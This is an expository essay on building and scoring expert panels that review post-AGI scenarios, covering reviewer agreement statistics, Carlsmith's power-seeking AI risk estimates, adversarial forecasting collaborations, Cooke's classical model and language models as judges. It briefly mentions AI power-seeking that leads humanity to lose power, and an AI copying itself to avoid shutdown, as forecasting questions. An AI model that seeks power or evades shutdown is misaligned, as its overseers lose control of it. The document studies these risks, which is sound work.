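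The teams volunteered and chose their own topics, so they may not represent social scientists in general. A pandemic is also an unfair test of theories developed in stable decades, although the organisers picked topics because researchers already had theories about how disease affects them. A scenario panel faces a less exacting question than a team predicting next month's level of polarisation, but it can't start with 39 months of relevant data.

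### What carries over and what doesn't

Arithmetic and accounting apply in any society. One country's exports are another country's imports, so a scenario in which every country has a trade surplus is wrong, however capable its machines are.

Physical limits also still apply when society changes, but people easily mistake the limits of their own methods for limits of nature. The classical economists were right that production needs energy, but they assumed that this energy had to come from farmland. Similarly, a data centre in 2045 will need electricity, but it may not need a power station that takes ten years to build. An engineer who can distinguish the two kinds of limit can say which part of her objection to a scenario would still apply after AGI.

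General mechanisms work as long as the conditions they depend on hold. Freeing prices ended rationing in Poland because it required little more than willing buyers and sellers. Raising output also required firms that knew how to compete and courts that enforced contracts, conditions Western economists had rarely had to think about. Economists reviewing a post-AGI scenario may likewise overlook conditions that have always held, such as that workers are human and need to eat and sleep.

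The ability to spot a missing step in a scenario seems to survive change particularly well, because a reviewer can ask what the furnaces will burn without knowing the answer. The evidence is indirect, since Ricardo never reviewed a scenario. But his theory would have led him to ask about fuel, and Odom's analysis identified the point at which Gorbachev's reforms would become uncontrollable. Both men would have been useful reviewers if they had raised these questions without trying to answer them.

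When society changes, experts predict magnitudes poorly, as the Polish figures show, and they predict timing poorly too. The limit to growth that classical economists expected still hasn't arrived two centuries later, and forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve. Institutional details may be the hardest to predict, since hardly anyone foresaw the oligarchs.

Suppose that in one scenario, cheap AI labour cuts wages by 60% by 2041, and parliament then pays every citizen a dividend from a tax on robots. An economist can check whether wages would fall under the scenario's assumptions and whether the tax would fund the dividend. Her training helps her much less in judging whether wages would fall by 60%, whether this would happen by 2041, and whether parliament would still exist to vote on the dividend.

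### A larger change than any of these

Even these upheavals were mild compared with what a post-AGI scenario describes. Industrialisation took generations. Coal use per head in England doubled only about every 50 years, so economists of Karl Marx's time could observe the effects and correct Ricardo's mistake. Reformers in Poland could study working market economies next door and still misjudged how their own would behave. In all these cases people did the work, owned the property and held the offices, and their needs were much the same as before. AGI could change all of that within a few years, and reviewers would have no neighbouring country where they could study the result.

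Some parts of a post-AGI world might be easier to predict. If thousands of copies of one AI system make most of the decisions in an industry, someone who has tested that system might predict the industry better than anyone can predict a parliament. This would favour AI researchers over economists, but only if the system behaved in the new society as it did in the tests.

A better test of reviewers would use whole scenarios. An organiser could choose industries or towns that seem about to change quickly and collect several detailed accounts of each one's future. Economists, historians, AI researchers and members of the public would rate the accounts before anyone knew the outcome. A scenario that doesn't come true may still have been plausible, so the organiser would need many cases to see whether a group's higher-rated scenarios came true more often. The organiser would also have to count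 how often something happened that reviewers had ruled out, since the classical economists and the Soviet specialists made that mistake.

A test based on history could give quicker results. The organiser could take accounts of real but little-known upheavals, remove the names and dates, change the outcome in half of them and ask reviewers which accounts are true. This test would be harder to run fairly, because some historians would recognise the originals and a clumsy change might give the answer away.

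Both tests should include small and large changes. If specialists do much better than the public when a factory closes but no better when a political system falls, an organiser has little reason to expect them to do better after AGI. If they keep their advantage in the largest upheavals on record, that would be the strongest evidence yet for putting them on a panel, although AGI might still bring a larger change than any in the test.

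## How much reviewers disagree, and why

An organiser who keeps the scores can check immediately whether reviewers agree, even though nobody can check their verdicts on a scenario set in 2045 until that year. If one reviewer gives a scenario nine out of ten for plausibility and another gives it two, at least one of them is badly wrong. When reviewers often differ this much, the verdict depends on who was on the panel.

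### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, r, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. Suppose judges score many scenarios out of ten, the scenarios' merits have a variance of 1, and different judges' scores for the same scenario have a variance of 4. Then r is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, two judges of the same scenario will differ by about 2.3 points on average, which is twice the average difference in merit between two scenarios.

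Averaging reviewers' scores helps because their errors partly cancel. If two individual reviewers' scores have a correlation of r, the average of k reviewers has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). This is the expected correlation between one panel's average scores and those of a second panel of the same size from the same pool. With an r of 0.2, sixteen reviewers give a reliability of 3.2/4, or 0.8.

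| Reviewers per scenario | Reliability if r is 0.2 | Reliability if r is 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

At an r of 0.2, getting from 0.8 to 0.9 takes another twenty reviewers.

r depends on the scenarios as well as the judges. If a screening stage removes the weak scenarios and the variance in merit falls from 1 to 0.25, r drops from 0.2 to about 0.06 even though the judges are as careful as before. A low r among finalists may mean only that the finalists are about equally good.

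### How well experts agree on ordinary work

Peer review gives an idea of how much disagreement to expect, because its reviewers judge work in fields that exist. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average correlation between reviewers' ratings (r) was 0.34, or 0.23 under a method that gives more weight to large studies. Some of the studies used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Its average was 0.17. Larger studies tended to find less agreement, so Bornmann and colleagues consider reports of high agreement less credible.

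Reviewers of grant applications do no better. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites an r of 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences and 0.19 for the sciences. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) list several other figures, including 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund and 0.29 at a Norwegian funder that had already tried to raise agreement. They calculate that a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement on applications to a European Union research programme, and suggests that the high quality of the applications may be part of the reason.

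In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent a tenth of the submitted papers to two committees that worked independently. The 2021 organisers ran a similar experiment, which they describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). According to *The Review Lottery* (2026), the two committees reached different decisions on 25.9% of the papers they both reviewed in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021.

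Those figures sound low because most papers are rejected by both committees. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and they disagree about a quarter. Then half of the papers each committee accepts, or 12.5% of all papers, are ones the other rejects. Committees that accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree about 37.5%, so the reviewers do better than chance, but an author with a borderline paper still needs luck.

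Reviewers also agree more easily on what is bad. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether a weak application deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time for the best applications. Part of this difference arises because failing scores covered a much wider range of the scale than passing ones. A scenario panel may likewise agree more easily on which entries to reject than on which should win.

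### The spread among Carlsmith's reviewers

The reviews of Carlsmith's report are the best public evidence on how far reviewers of AI futures disagree.

Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. The twelve published reviewers' estimates ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares), a ratio of nearly four million. The median was a little under 3%. Even without the two lowest estimates, the highest is almost 200 times the lowest remaining one.

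The table breaks these estimates down by premise. Each probability assumes the premises above it are true. "Aligned" means a system doesn't seek power in ways its designers didn't intend. Soares answered most of the questions in a different form, so the ranges for the last five premises exclude him.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers' range | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
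| Powerful, goal-directed AI becomes feasible | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power with serious effects | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Below 1% to 95% | 5% |
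| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Below 0.1% to 98% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

Thorstad and another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, agreed on much of the argument but reached very different overall probabilities. They gave almost the same probability that the technology would be feasible (75% and 77%), and both were 98% sure that a permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe. But Thorstad's six probabilities multiply to about 0.00002% and Kokotajlo's to about 44%. Most of the gap comes from two premises, which a single plausibility score would not have shown. Kokotajlo's probability that alignment would be difficult was 750 times Thorstad's, and his probability that humanity would lose power was 190 times Thorstad's.

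An intraclass correlation (r) needs several items, and these people reviewed only one report, but treating its six premises as items gives a rough figure. For the nine reviewers who put a number on every premise, r is about 0.1. For the twenty superforecasters who did so in September 2022, it is about 0.35. The superforecasters' r is higher because their estimates varied more from premise to premise, not because they agreed more on each one. On a typical premise, their answers had a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points, compared with 26 for the reviewers.

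### Why the superforecasters' numbers don't multiply

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to 5.1%, which matches his overall estimate. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.58 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.4, or about 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%.

This can happen even if everyone multiplies correctly. Suppose three reviewers each give 90% to a different one of three premises and 10% to the other two. The median for every premise is then 10%, and the medians multiply to 0.1%. But each reviewer's own figures multiply to 0.9%, so the median overall estimate is nine times as high.

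Some superforecasters also gave overall estimates that didn't match the probabilities they gave the premises. One person's six probabilities multiply to 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%. Another's multiply to 0.007%, but their overall estimate was 5%. They may have distrusted the multiplication or based their overall estimates on a general sense of the danger.

The mismatch ran the other way in September 2022, when the 21 superforecasters had worked alone. The product of their median estimates for the steps was 0.9%, while their median overall estimate was 0.3%. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, and other superforecasters joined them. By May 2023 the product had fallen by about three quarters and the overall estimate had more than tripled. To know what this group believed, a reader therefore has to decide whether to trust its estimates for the steps or its overall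 estimate.

### Would another panel pick the same winners?

Contests could provide better data, because their judges score many entries. But the Future of Life Institute announced the results of its two contests without judges' scores, and so did Open Philanthropy. Nobody can work out from those announcements how much the judges agreed. An organiser could fix this by publishing each judge's score for each entry, with the names removed.

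In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023), Open Philanthropy says it can easily imagine a different panel reasonably choosing different winners. It awarded six prizes from 135 submissions.

A rough calculation suggests that a second panel of four judges would, on average, have chosen only one or two of the same six winners. This assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, that r was 0.2, and that four judges scored every essay, which makes the reliability of their average 0.5. If both panels had instead picked the better half of the essays, two thirds of their choices would have matched. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* similarly concluded that accepting fewer papers would make the outcomes at NeurIPS more arbitrary.

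### Noise and different readings

Reviewers may disagree because their scores contain noise, or because they read the question differently, know different things, or have different views of how the world works.

Hesselberg and colleagues use a classification by Kahneman and two co-authors that separates three kinds of noise. Some judges are always harsher than others, some are harsh only about particular kinds of case, and any judge may score the same case differently on another day. Evidence from grant review suggests that replacing the harshest judges would do little to reduce disagreement. Across 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders, stable tendencies of individual reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. The applications accounted for 24.1%, and more than half remained unexplained.

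Noise affects the AI estimates too, as the superforecasters' inconsistent figures show. Changes over time are harder to interpret. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10% within about a year, which could reflect new evidence rather than noise. But noise should mostly cancel out in the medians of large groups, so it can't easily explain why one group's median stays far above another's.

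Different readings of the premises explain more of the disagreement. One superforecaster gave two forecasts for every premise because "strategic awareness", a term in Carlsmith's definition of the AI systems, could mean two things. The last premise caused even more trouble because it requires a value judgement, so two reviewers could agree on every event up to 2070 and still give different answers. Aschenbrenner gave it only 50%, partly because the AI systems' values might be better than human ones.

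The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is about 25 times the superforecasters' when this premise is included and about 10 times when it is left out. Most of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about whether misaligned systems would seek power and whether people would fail to stop them.

The structure of the questions may also push estimates down. Soares and another reviewer, Eli Lifland, argued that people hesitate to give very high probabilities to individual steps. If the right probability for each of six steps is 95%, the whole argument should get about 74%, but a cautious reviewer who gives each step 80% ends up with 26%. Lifland would rather ask how the world could get to a point where nobody builds a dangerous system, because that question draws attention to how many developers would have to behave well. Carlsmith replied that asking about good outcomes in general would bring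 in too many other subjects, such as the misuse of AI.

Readers in the discussion under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* disagreed about whether the most extreme answers were legitimate. One laughed at Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%. Another pointed out that someone who considers millions of possible futures must give most of them tiny probabilities, but also found some of the reviewers' figures ridiculous.

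### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested several explanations for why specialists and superforecasters were still far apart after its persuasion tournament. It recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The worried participants were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and others in effective altruism. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap between the groups is weak evidence of how much experts in general disagree.

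The participants read background material, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Over that time, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

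The definition left little room for different readings. It covered extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below one million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year. The two groups could also summarise each other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues regard this as moderate evidence against the idea that misunderstanding or lack of effort caused the disagreement.

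The institute wanted to know whether the groups disagreed because they expected different things in the next few years, since events would soon settle that kind of disagreement. It asked them for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

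Even a question that matters a great deal to one person may do little to narrow the gap between the groups' estimates. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a worried participant starts at 25%. There is a 20% chance of an answer that would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and otherwise it would rise to 29.7%. The worried participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or harmful power-seeking in practice. Near-term economic effects, a common subject in scenarios, would have changed few minds.

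Other evidence also counts against the idea that reviewers disagree simply because some of them lack knowledge. Good Judgment classified ten of the 21 superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report as AI experts, and their overall estimates ran from zero to 15%. In the Norwegian data, reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite. But some knowledge is hard to put into words, and someone who has trained AI systems for years may have learned things that a sceptic can't pick up from eight weeks of discussion.

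Eight weeks may also be too short for people to admit that they were wrong. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done joint research with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but many better understood when it applied.

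### Different starting points

A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann helps explain the disagreement that remains. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises it, rational people can't disagree if they start from the same probabilities and have common knowledge of one another's current estimates and rationality. People who still disagree after a long and honest exchange may have started from different probabilities, or may not be reasoning as the theorem requires.

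The institute's participants started from different places. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals of most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Both groups appealed to history, but they can't learn from it which set of cases AGI belongs to.

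The sceptics and the worried participants agreed on more than their risk estimates for 2100 suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. When asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave 30% and the worried participants 40%. They disagreed most about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Reviewers with those two views would probably reach opposite verdicts on a scenario set in 2045 because of its date, before reading the details.

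"Worldview" may partly be a label for disagreement that the other explanations don't account for. The institute inferred it from what participants wrote and didn't test it directly. Loyalty may also play a part, since one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. That could be sensible, because a change of mind among careful people suggests they have learned something, but it could also mean that people believe what their friends believe.

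### When agreement proves little

If the institute had recruited only the eleven sceptics, its report would have described a careful panel with a median estimate of about 0.1%. With only the worried participants, the median would have been 20% or more. At least one of these panels would have been badly wrong, however closely its members agreed.

The intraclass correlation can't detect a bias that all the reviewers share, because it counts any difference they all perceive as a real difference between the items. If every reviewer dislikes scenarios in which governments work well, those scenarios will consistently get low scores and the correlation will be high. Hesselberg and colleagues note that very high agreement can be a sign that reviewers are too alike to notice what the others miss.

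*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites studies in which panel discussions brought reviewers closer to agreement without making the final score more reliable. Members of one panel may persuade one another, but a second panel discussing the same application may settle on a different score.

Adding more reviewers of the same type doesn't remove a bias they share. Suppose that every reviewer overrates a scenario by two points for the same reason, and that their other errors are independent, with a standard deviation of one point. Going from ten reviewers to a hundred reduces the random error in their average from about 0.3 points to 0.1, but the average will still be about two points too high.

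## How to build a panel without true experts

Adding more reviewers isn't enough, so the organiser has to choose carefully whom to recruit and what to ask each person. A contest entry for 2045 might include a timeline in which GDP rises by 25% in 2041. (The Future of Life Institute gave that growth figure as an example in its rules.) By 2041, AI systems do most office work, and robots build factories and power stations. The great powers keep the peace by inspecting one another's data centres, and a tax on AI companies funds a dividend for every citizen. Hardly anyone knows enough about AI, production, politics and public finance to judge all of it.

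### Matching claims to reviewers

A question that has no true experts can be divided into parts that specialists can judge, as was done in a study of radioactive waste in Nevada. *A Common-Sense Probabilistic Approach to Assessing Inadvertent Human Intrusion*, by Black, Hooten and colleagues, describes a 1996 panel on the chance that settlers looking for water would drill into the waste within 10,000 years. The organisers first drew a diagram of what would affect that chance, such as how long a settlement would last and how many wells it would need, and then chose ten disciplines to cover those factors, from demography to drilling technology. Specialists estimated the factors in their own field, and the rest of the panel could question them or disagree. At the WIPP, by contrast, each team had imagined whole futures.

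The contest entry divides up in a similar way.

| Claim | Who can vouch for it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability: AI systems can do most office work by 2041 | AI researchers, with a forecaster to question the date | Whether employers will use the systems |
| Production: factories and power stations multiply fast enough | Engineers who have built some | How much faster construction goes when AI plans it |
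| Politics: inspections keep the great powers at peace | Security analysts and historians of arms control | Whether AI systems with aims of their own would upset the bargain |
| Distribution: the tax pays for the dividend | Specialists in public finance | Whether people would be content to live on it |

The 25% depends on several of these claims. Suppose that labour, human and artificial, accounts for 60% of production, and equipment and buildings account for the other 40%. In a standard growth calculation, output rises by about 25% in a year if the amount of work done grows by 30% and the stock of equipment and buildings grows by 18%. An economist can do this calculation, but she needs the AI researcher to estimate the 30% and the engineer to estimate the 18%. If the engineer thinks the stock can grow by only 3%, the estimate of output growth falls to about 18%.

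Mistakes are easy to miss where one specialist's answer becomes another's starting point. An AI researcher's estimate of 30% may mean that AI systems can do 30% more tasks in tests, while the economist needs to know how much more work gets done in actual offices. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial by METR in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial is a good reason to measure AI's effect on output instead of asking users to estimate it.

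The two specialists on either side of a link should therefore agree in writing on what the figure means. Someone else, perhaps a forecaster or a generalist, also has to read the whole entry, because some links join distant parts of it. For example, foreign inspectors might slow the data centres whose profits pay for the dividend. In Nevada the whole panel debated and redrew the diagram before anyone estimated a probability.

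The Nevada panel also assumed that technology and society would stay as they were, because it thought nobody could predict how they would change. It wanted a new review every 25 years in case they did change. A post-AGI panel can't make that assumption, but it can also hold repeat reviews, scoring the entry again as the early dates on the entry's timeline pass.

### Cooke's classical model

Three economists may still give three different answers about growth. Roger Cooke's classical model, a form of expert elicitation that he developed in the 1980s, decides how much each answer should count by testing the people who gave it. Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, describe its use in a World Health Organization study of diseases carried by food. The method has five steps:

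1. Each expert answers test questions from her own field. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the expert doesn't. She usually gives three figures for each question: a low one that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.
2. The organiser scores her calibration. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall below her low figure about once, above her high figure about once, and about nine times on each side of the middle in between. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
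3. The organiser scores how informative she is, which depends on how narrow her ranges are. Otherwise an expert could do well by answering every question with an enormous range.
4. The organiser multiplies the two scores to get her weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a threshold get no weight.
5. The organiser combines the experts' probability distributions for the real question according to these weights.

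Suppose an economist gives a low, middle and high figure for each of 20 questions. The truth falls below her low figure once, between her low and middle figures eight times, between her middle and high figures nine times, and above her high figure twice. Her calibration score is about 0.83. A second economist, whose counts in the same order are four, seven, six and three, scores about 0.026. Even if the second is twice as informative, the first gets about 94% of the weight. Cooke intended calibration to dominate so that experts can't make up for being wrong by being precise.

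For one test question in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, but when the organisers combined the experts' full distributions, the median of the combined distribution was close to 200.

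Cooke and colleagues also checked whether the weights help with new questions. For each of 49 studies, they calculated weights from about 80% of the test questions and tried them on the rest. The weighted panel beat a panel with equal weights in 42 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that earlier checks judged the method by its own scoring formula and on the same questions that had set the weights. The newer check improves on these by using separate questions, but it still relies on Cooke's formula.

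The results were weaker in the World Health Organization study, where 72 experts took part remotely and none had used the method before. Only four of the 72 met the usual 5% standard of calibration, compared with 29% of experts in other studies. Weighting the experts still beat treating them equally in 69% of the panels, but it had done so in 97% of earlier studies on the same kind of comparison.

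### Test questions for a world that doesn't exist

Cooke's model needs test questions that resemble the real ones. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* asked experts to predict food prices, so it could test them on earlier changes in food prices. No post-AGI economy has existed yet, so questions about past growth, like those Resources for the Future gave its economists, can only cover the pre-AGI economy.

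Near-term questions about AI are the obvious substitute. An organiser could ask for the length of the longest software task the best AI system will complete by next December, and mark the answers before the contest ends. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes predictions as preferable to questions about the past. But it cites work suggesting that ten questions are too few to tell whether someone is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

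A further problem with AI questions is that one breakthrough can change the answers to most of them. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that this dependence makes well-calibrated experts look poorly calibrated. In its simulations, a test meant to reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. Calleo also estimates that in three real studies, 18 to 21 test questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, even a thousand questions contain no more information than about 15 independent ones. An expert could therefore fail the whole test by underestimating one advance in language models.

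It is also unclear whether success on these questions predicts good judgement about 2045. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) tried another substitute, the ability to predict one's colleagues' answers. Only four of about 50 correlations between this ability and other answers were statistically significant, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

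Despite these results, near-term forecasts may still expose someone who is wildly overconfident about everything. If half of next year's figures fall outside an economist's 90% ranges, an organiser has good reason to doubt her range for 2041. The organiser should include questions about power stations, wages and legislation as well as AI, so that one surprise doesn't decide the test. But it would be a mistake to give one economist 16 times another's weight on the entry because she did better on next year's questions.

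### Scoring alone before discussion

If the panel starts with a discussion, the most senior economist may speak first and the others may adjust their views to hers. The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, is meant to prevent this. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, sometimes for several rounds. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* criticises Delphi for forcing experts to agree, which is a fair objection when the organiser repeats the rounds until the answers converge.

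The IDEA protocol is a newer version that doesn't aim for consensus. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. In the contest example, each economist would first study the entry and privately write down her lowest, highest and best estimates of growth in 2041, assuming the other claims are true. She would then see everyone's estimates without names and discuss the reasons for the differences. Afterwards she would privately give a second set of estimates, and the organiser would combine everyone's second sets mathematically.

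According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, sharing information improves the accuracy of Delphi-style forecasts, and IDEA did well against prediction markets in early studies. Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues (2022), in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, recommend IDEA for journal reviewers but say nobody has tested whether it brings the same benefits there. Scenario review differs at least as much as journal review does from the questions on which IDEA has succeeded. The best argument for using it is that it costs little and records what people thought before they heard from one another. If the first scores range from two to nine and the second from five to six, readers should see both, because the discussion may have brought the scores closer together without making them more accurate.

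*Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues* used IDEA for a related subject, the overlap of AI, national security and human enhancement. Its 33 participants included philosophers, computer scientists and members of the armed forces. The project team recruited some of the participants and asked these recruits to suggest others. This is a quick way to find specialists, but people tend to suggest colleagues who think like them.

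One remedy is to deliberately recruit people who disagree. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training in the same organisation often disagree sharply about AGI, so an organiser should look at what candidates have already said, not just at their institutions. For the 25% figure, she could invite one economist who has argued that AI will cause explosive growth and one who has argued that it won't.

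Sarma and colleagues also want panels to establish whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. The two economists might find they accept the same figure for new power stations but disagree about how easily machines can replace people in the remaining jobs. The entry's author would then know what to explain. The Forecasting Research Institute's eight weeks of debate suggest that neither economist would change her mind much.

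### Reporting the spread and the refusals

If five reviewers give the entry two out of ten for plausibility and four give it nine, the average is 5.1. None of them thinks the entry is moderately plausible, so the organiser should publish all nine scores.

Averaging ranges causes a similar problem. One economist might expect growth of 2% to 4% in 2041 and another 20% to 30%. Averaging their low and high figures gives 11% to 17%, a range neither believes. Mixing their distributions instead keeps both possibilities. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that averages of single best guesses can be so unstable that adding more experts, or more varied ones, makes them worse. More experts and more variety help when the experts give distributions.

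If the organiser recruited opponents, she must say so, or readers may mistake the gap between them for the spread among economists in general.

Readers also need to know who refused to take part. Suppose an organiser invites 40 economists and ten accept. Eight of the ten call the entry plausible, but only five of the 30 who declined would have said the same. The panel reports 80% support, although only about 33% of the economists invited find the entry plausible. This could easily happen if economists who think the subject silly don't want to spend a weekend on it. In the 2022 tournament, three superforecasters withdrew for roughly this reason. An organiser can publish the number of invitations and refusals in each discipline, and ask those who decline for a one-line answer to the main question.

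The list of reviewers should also give their employers, their fees and the source of the money. Sarma and colleagues state that RAND paid for their report from its own income and from donations, and they tell readers where to find the donors' names. Readers can then check who the donors are, though this can't prove that the donors had no influence. Scoring can still be anonymous, since the reviewers' names could be published once the process is over, as Marcoci and colleagues suggest.

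### Breadth, depth and lay members

A panel of twelve could have one person from each of twelve disciplines, or three people for each of the four claims. The first panel would catch more kinds of mistake, but it would have only one economist, so its verdict on growth would depend on which economist the organiser chose.

Three reviewers per claim isn't many either. If the correlation between individual reviewers' scores is 0.2, the average of twelve scores has a reliability of 0.75, and the average of three has a reliability of only 0.43. Dividing up the entry therefore makes each verdict less reliable unless reviewers agree more when they keep to their own subject, and the Norwegian grant data give little reason to expect that. An organiser with few places should assign several reviewers to the claims that the rest of the entry depends on, which here are those about AI capability and production,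 and accept one or two for the others.

In *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993), Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz argued for a wider circle of reviewers when the facts are uncertain, people disagree about values, much is at stake and a decision is urgent. Ordinary peer review works when a field has settled methods and its members can check one another's work. When those methods can't answer the question, they want an "extended peer community" that includes the people the decision affects. These people know local facts that specialists miss, and they can object when a value judgement is presented as a technical one.

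A post-AGI scenario fits much of this description, although a contest doesn't usually involve an urgent decision. The entry's claim that people will live contentedly on a dividend involves a judgement about what a good life is, and an economist has no special authority on that. Someone who has lost a job to automation knows something about how it feels to live on a payment. Neither she nor the economist knows how it would feel if nearly everyone lived that way.

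The Nevada study is a good example of what outsiders can add. Before the specialists met, the organisers held a workshop for scientists, local interests and representatives of the public. Participants suggested that the study should consider towns as well as isolated homesteads, and the specialists developed three scenarios involving towns. They put the chance of someone drilling into the waste at about 0.03% for homesteaders and about 10% for a town in nearby Jackass Flats whose residents spread into the surrounding valleys. A scientist may have made the suggestion, and nobody can check the 10%, but if the specialists had kept to the original diagram, they would have given much less attention to what became the main risk.

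Marcoci and colleagues go further and would let lay people score academic papers, citing evidence that groups of them can predict which findings other researchers will replicate. Those predictions can be checked by repeating the experiment. There is no comparable evidence for lay scores of the entry's growth figure, and in the 2022 tournament the public's forecasts were much less accurate than those of experts and superforecasters. Lay members would be most useful early on, when the panel decides which questions to ask, and in judging the parts about daily life. The organiser should report their scores separately so that readers can see whether they differ from the specialists'.

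### Language models as reviewers

An organiser with 144 entries could give some of the work to language models, which can read every entry in an afternoon. Ten models would provide less information than ten independent reviewers, though, because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models used as judges. Together, the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. At the same correlation, a hundred models would provide about as much as 4.6, and no number would provide as much as five.

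Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored these shared errors. They recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find the mistakes that models share. This works for exam questions but not for scenarios set in 2045, because nobody has trusted answers for those.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, as did models from the same developer. Using several developers' models should therefore help somewhat. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of AI judge. It found that the judges agreed with one another more than with human markers, and that both kinds tended to give lower marks than people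 did. Uniformly low marks wouldn't change the ranking in a contest, but they would be a problem for a panel that has to decide whether an entry is plausible at all.

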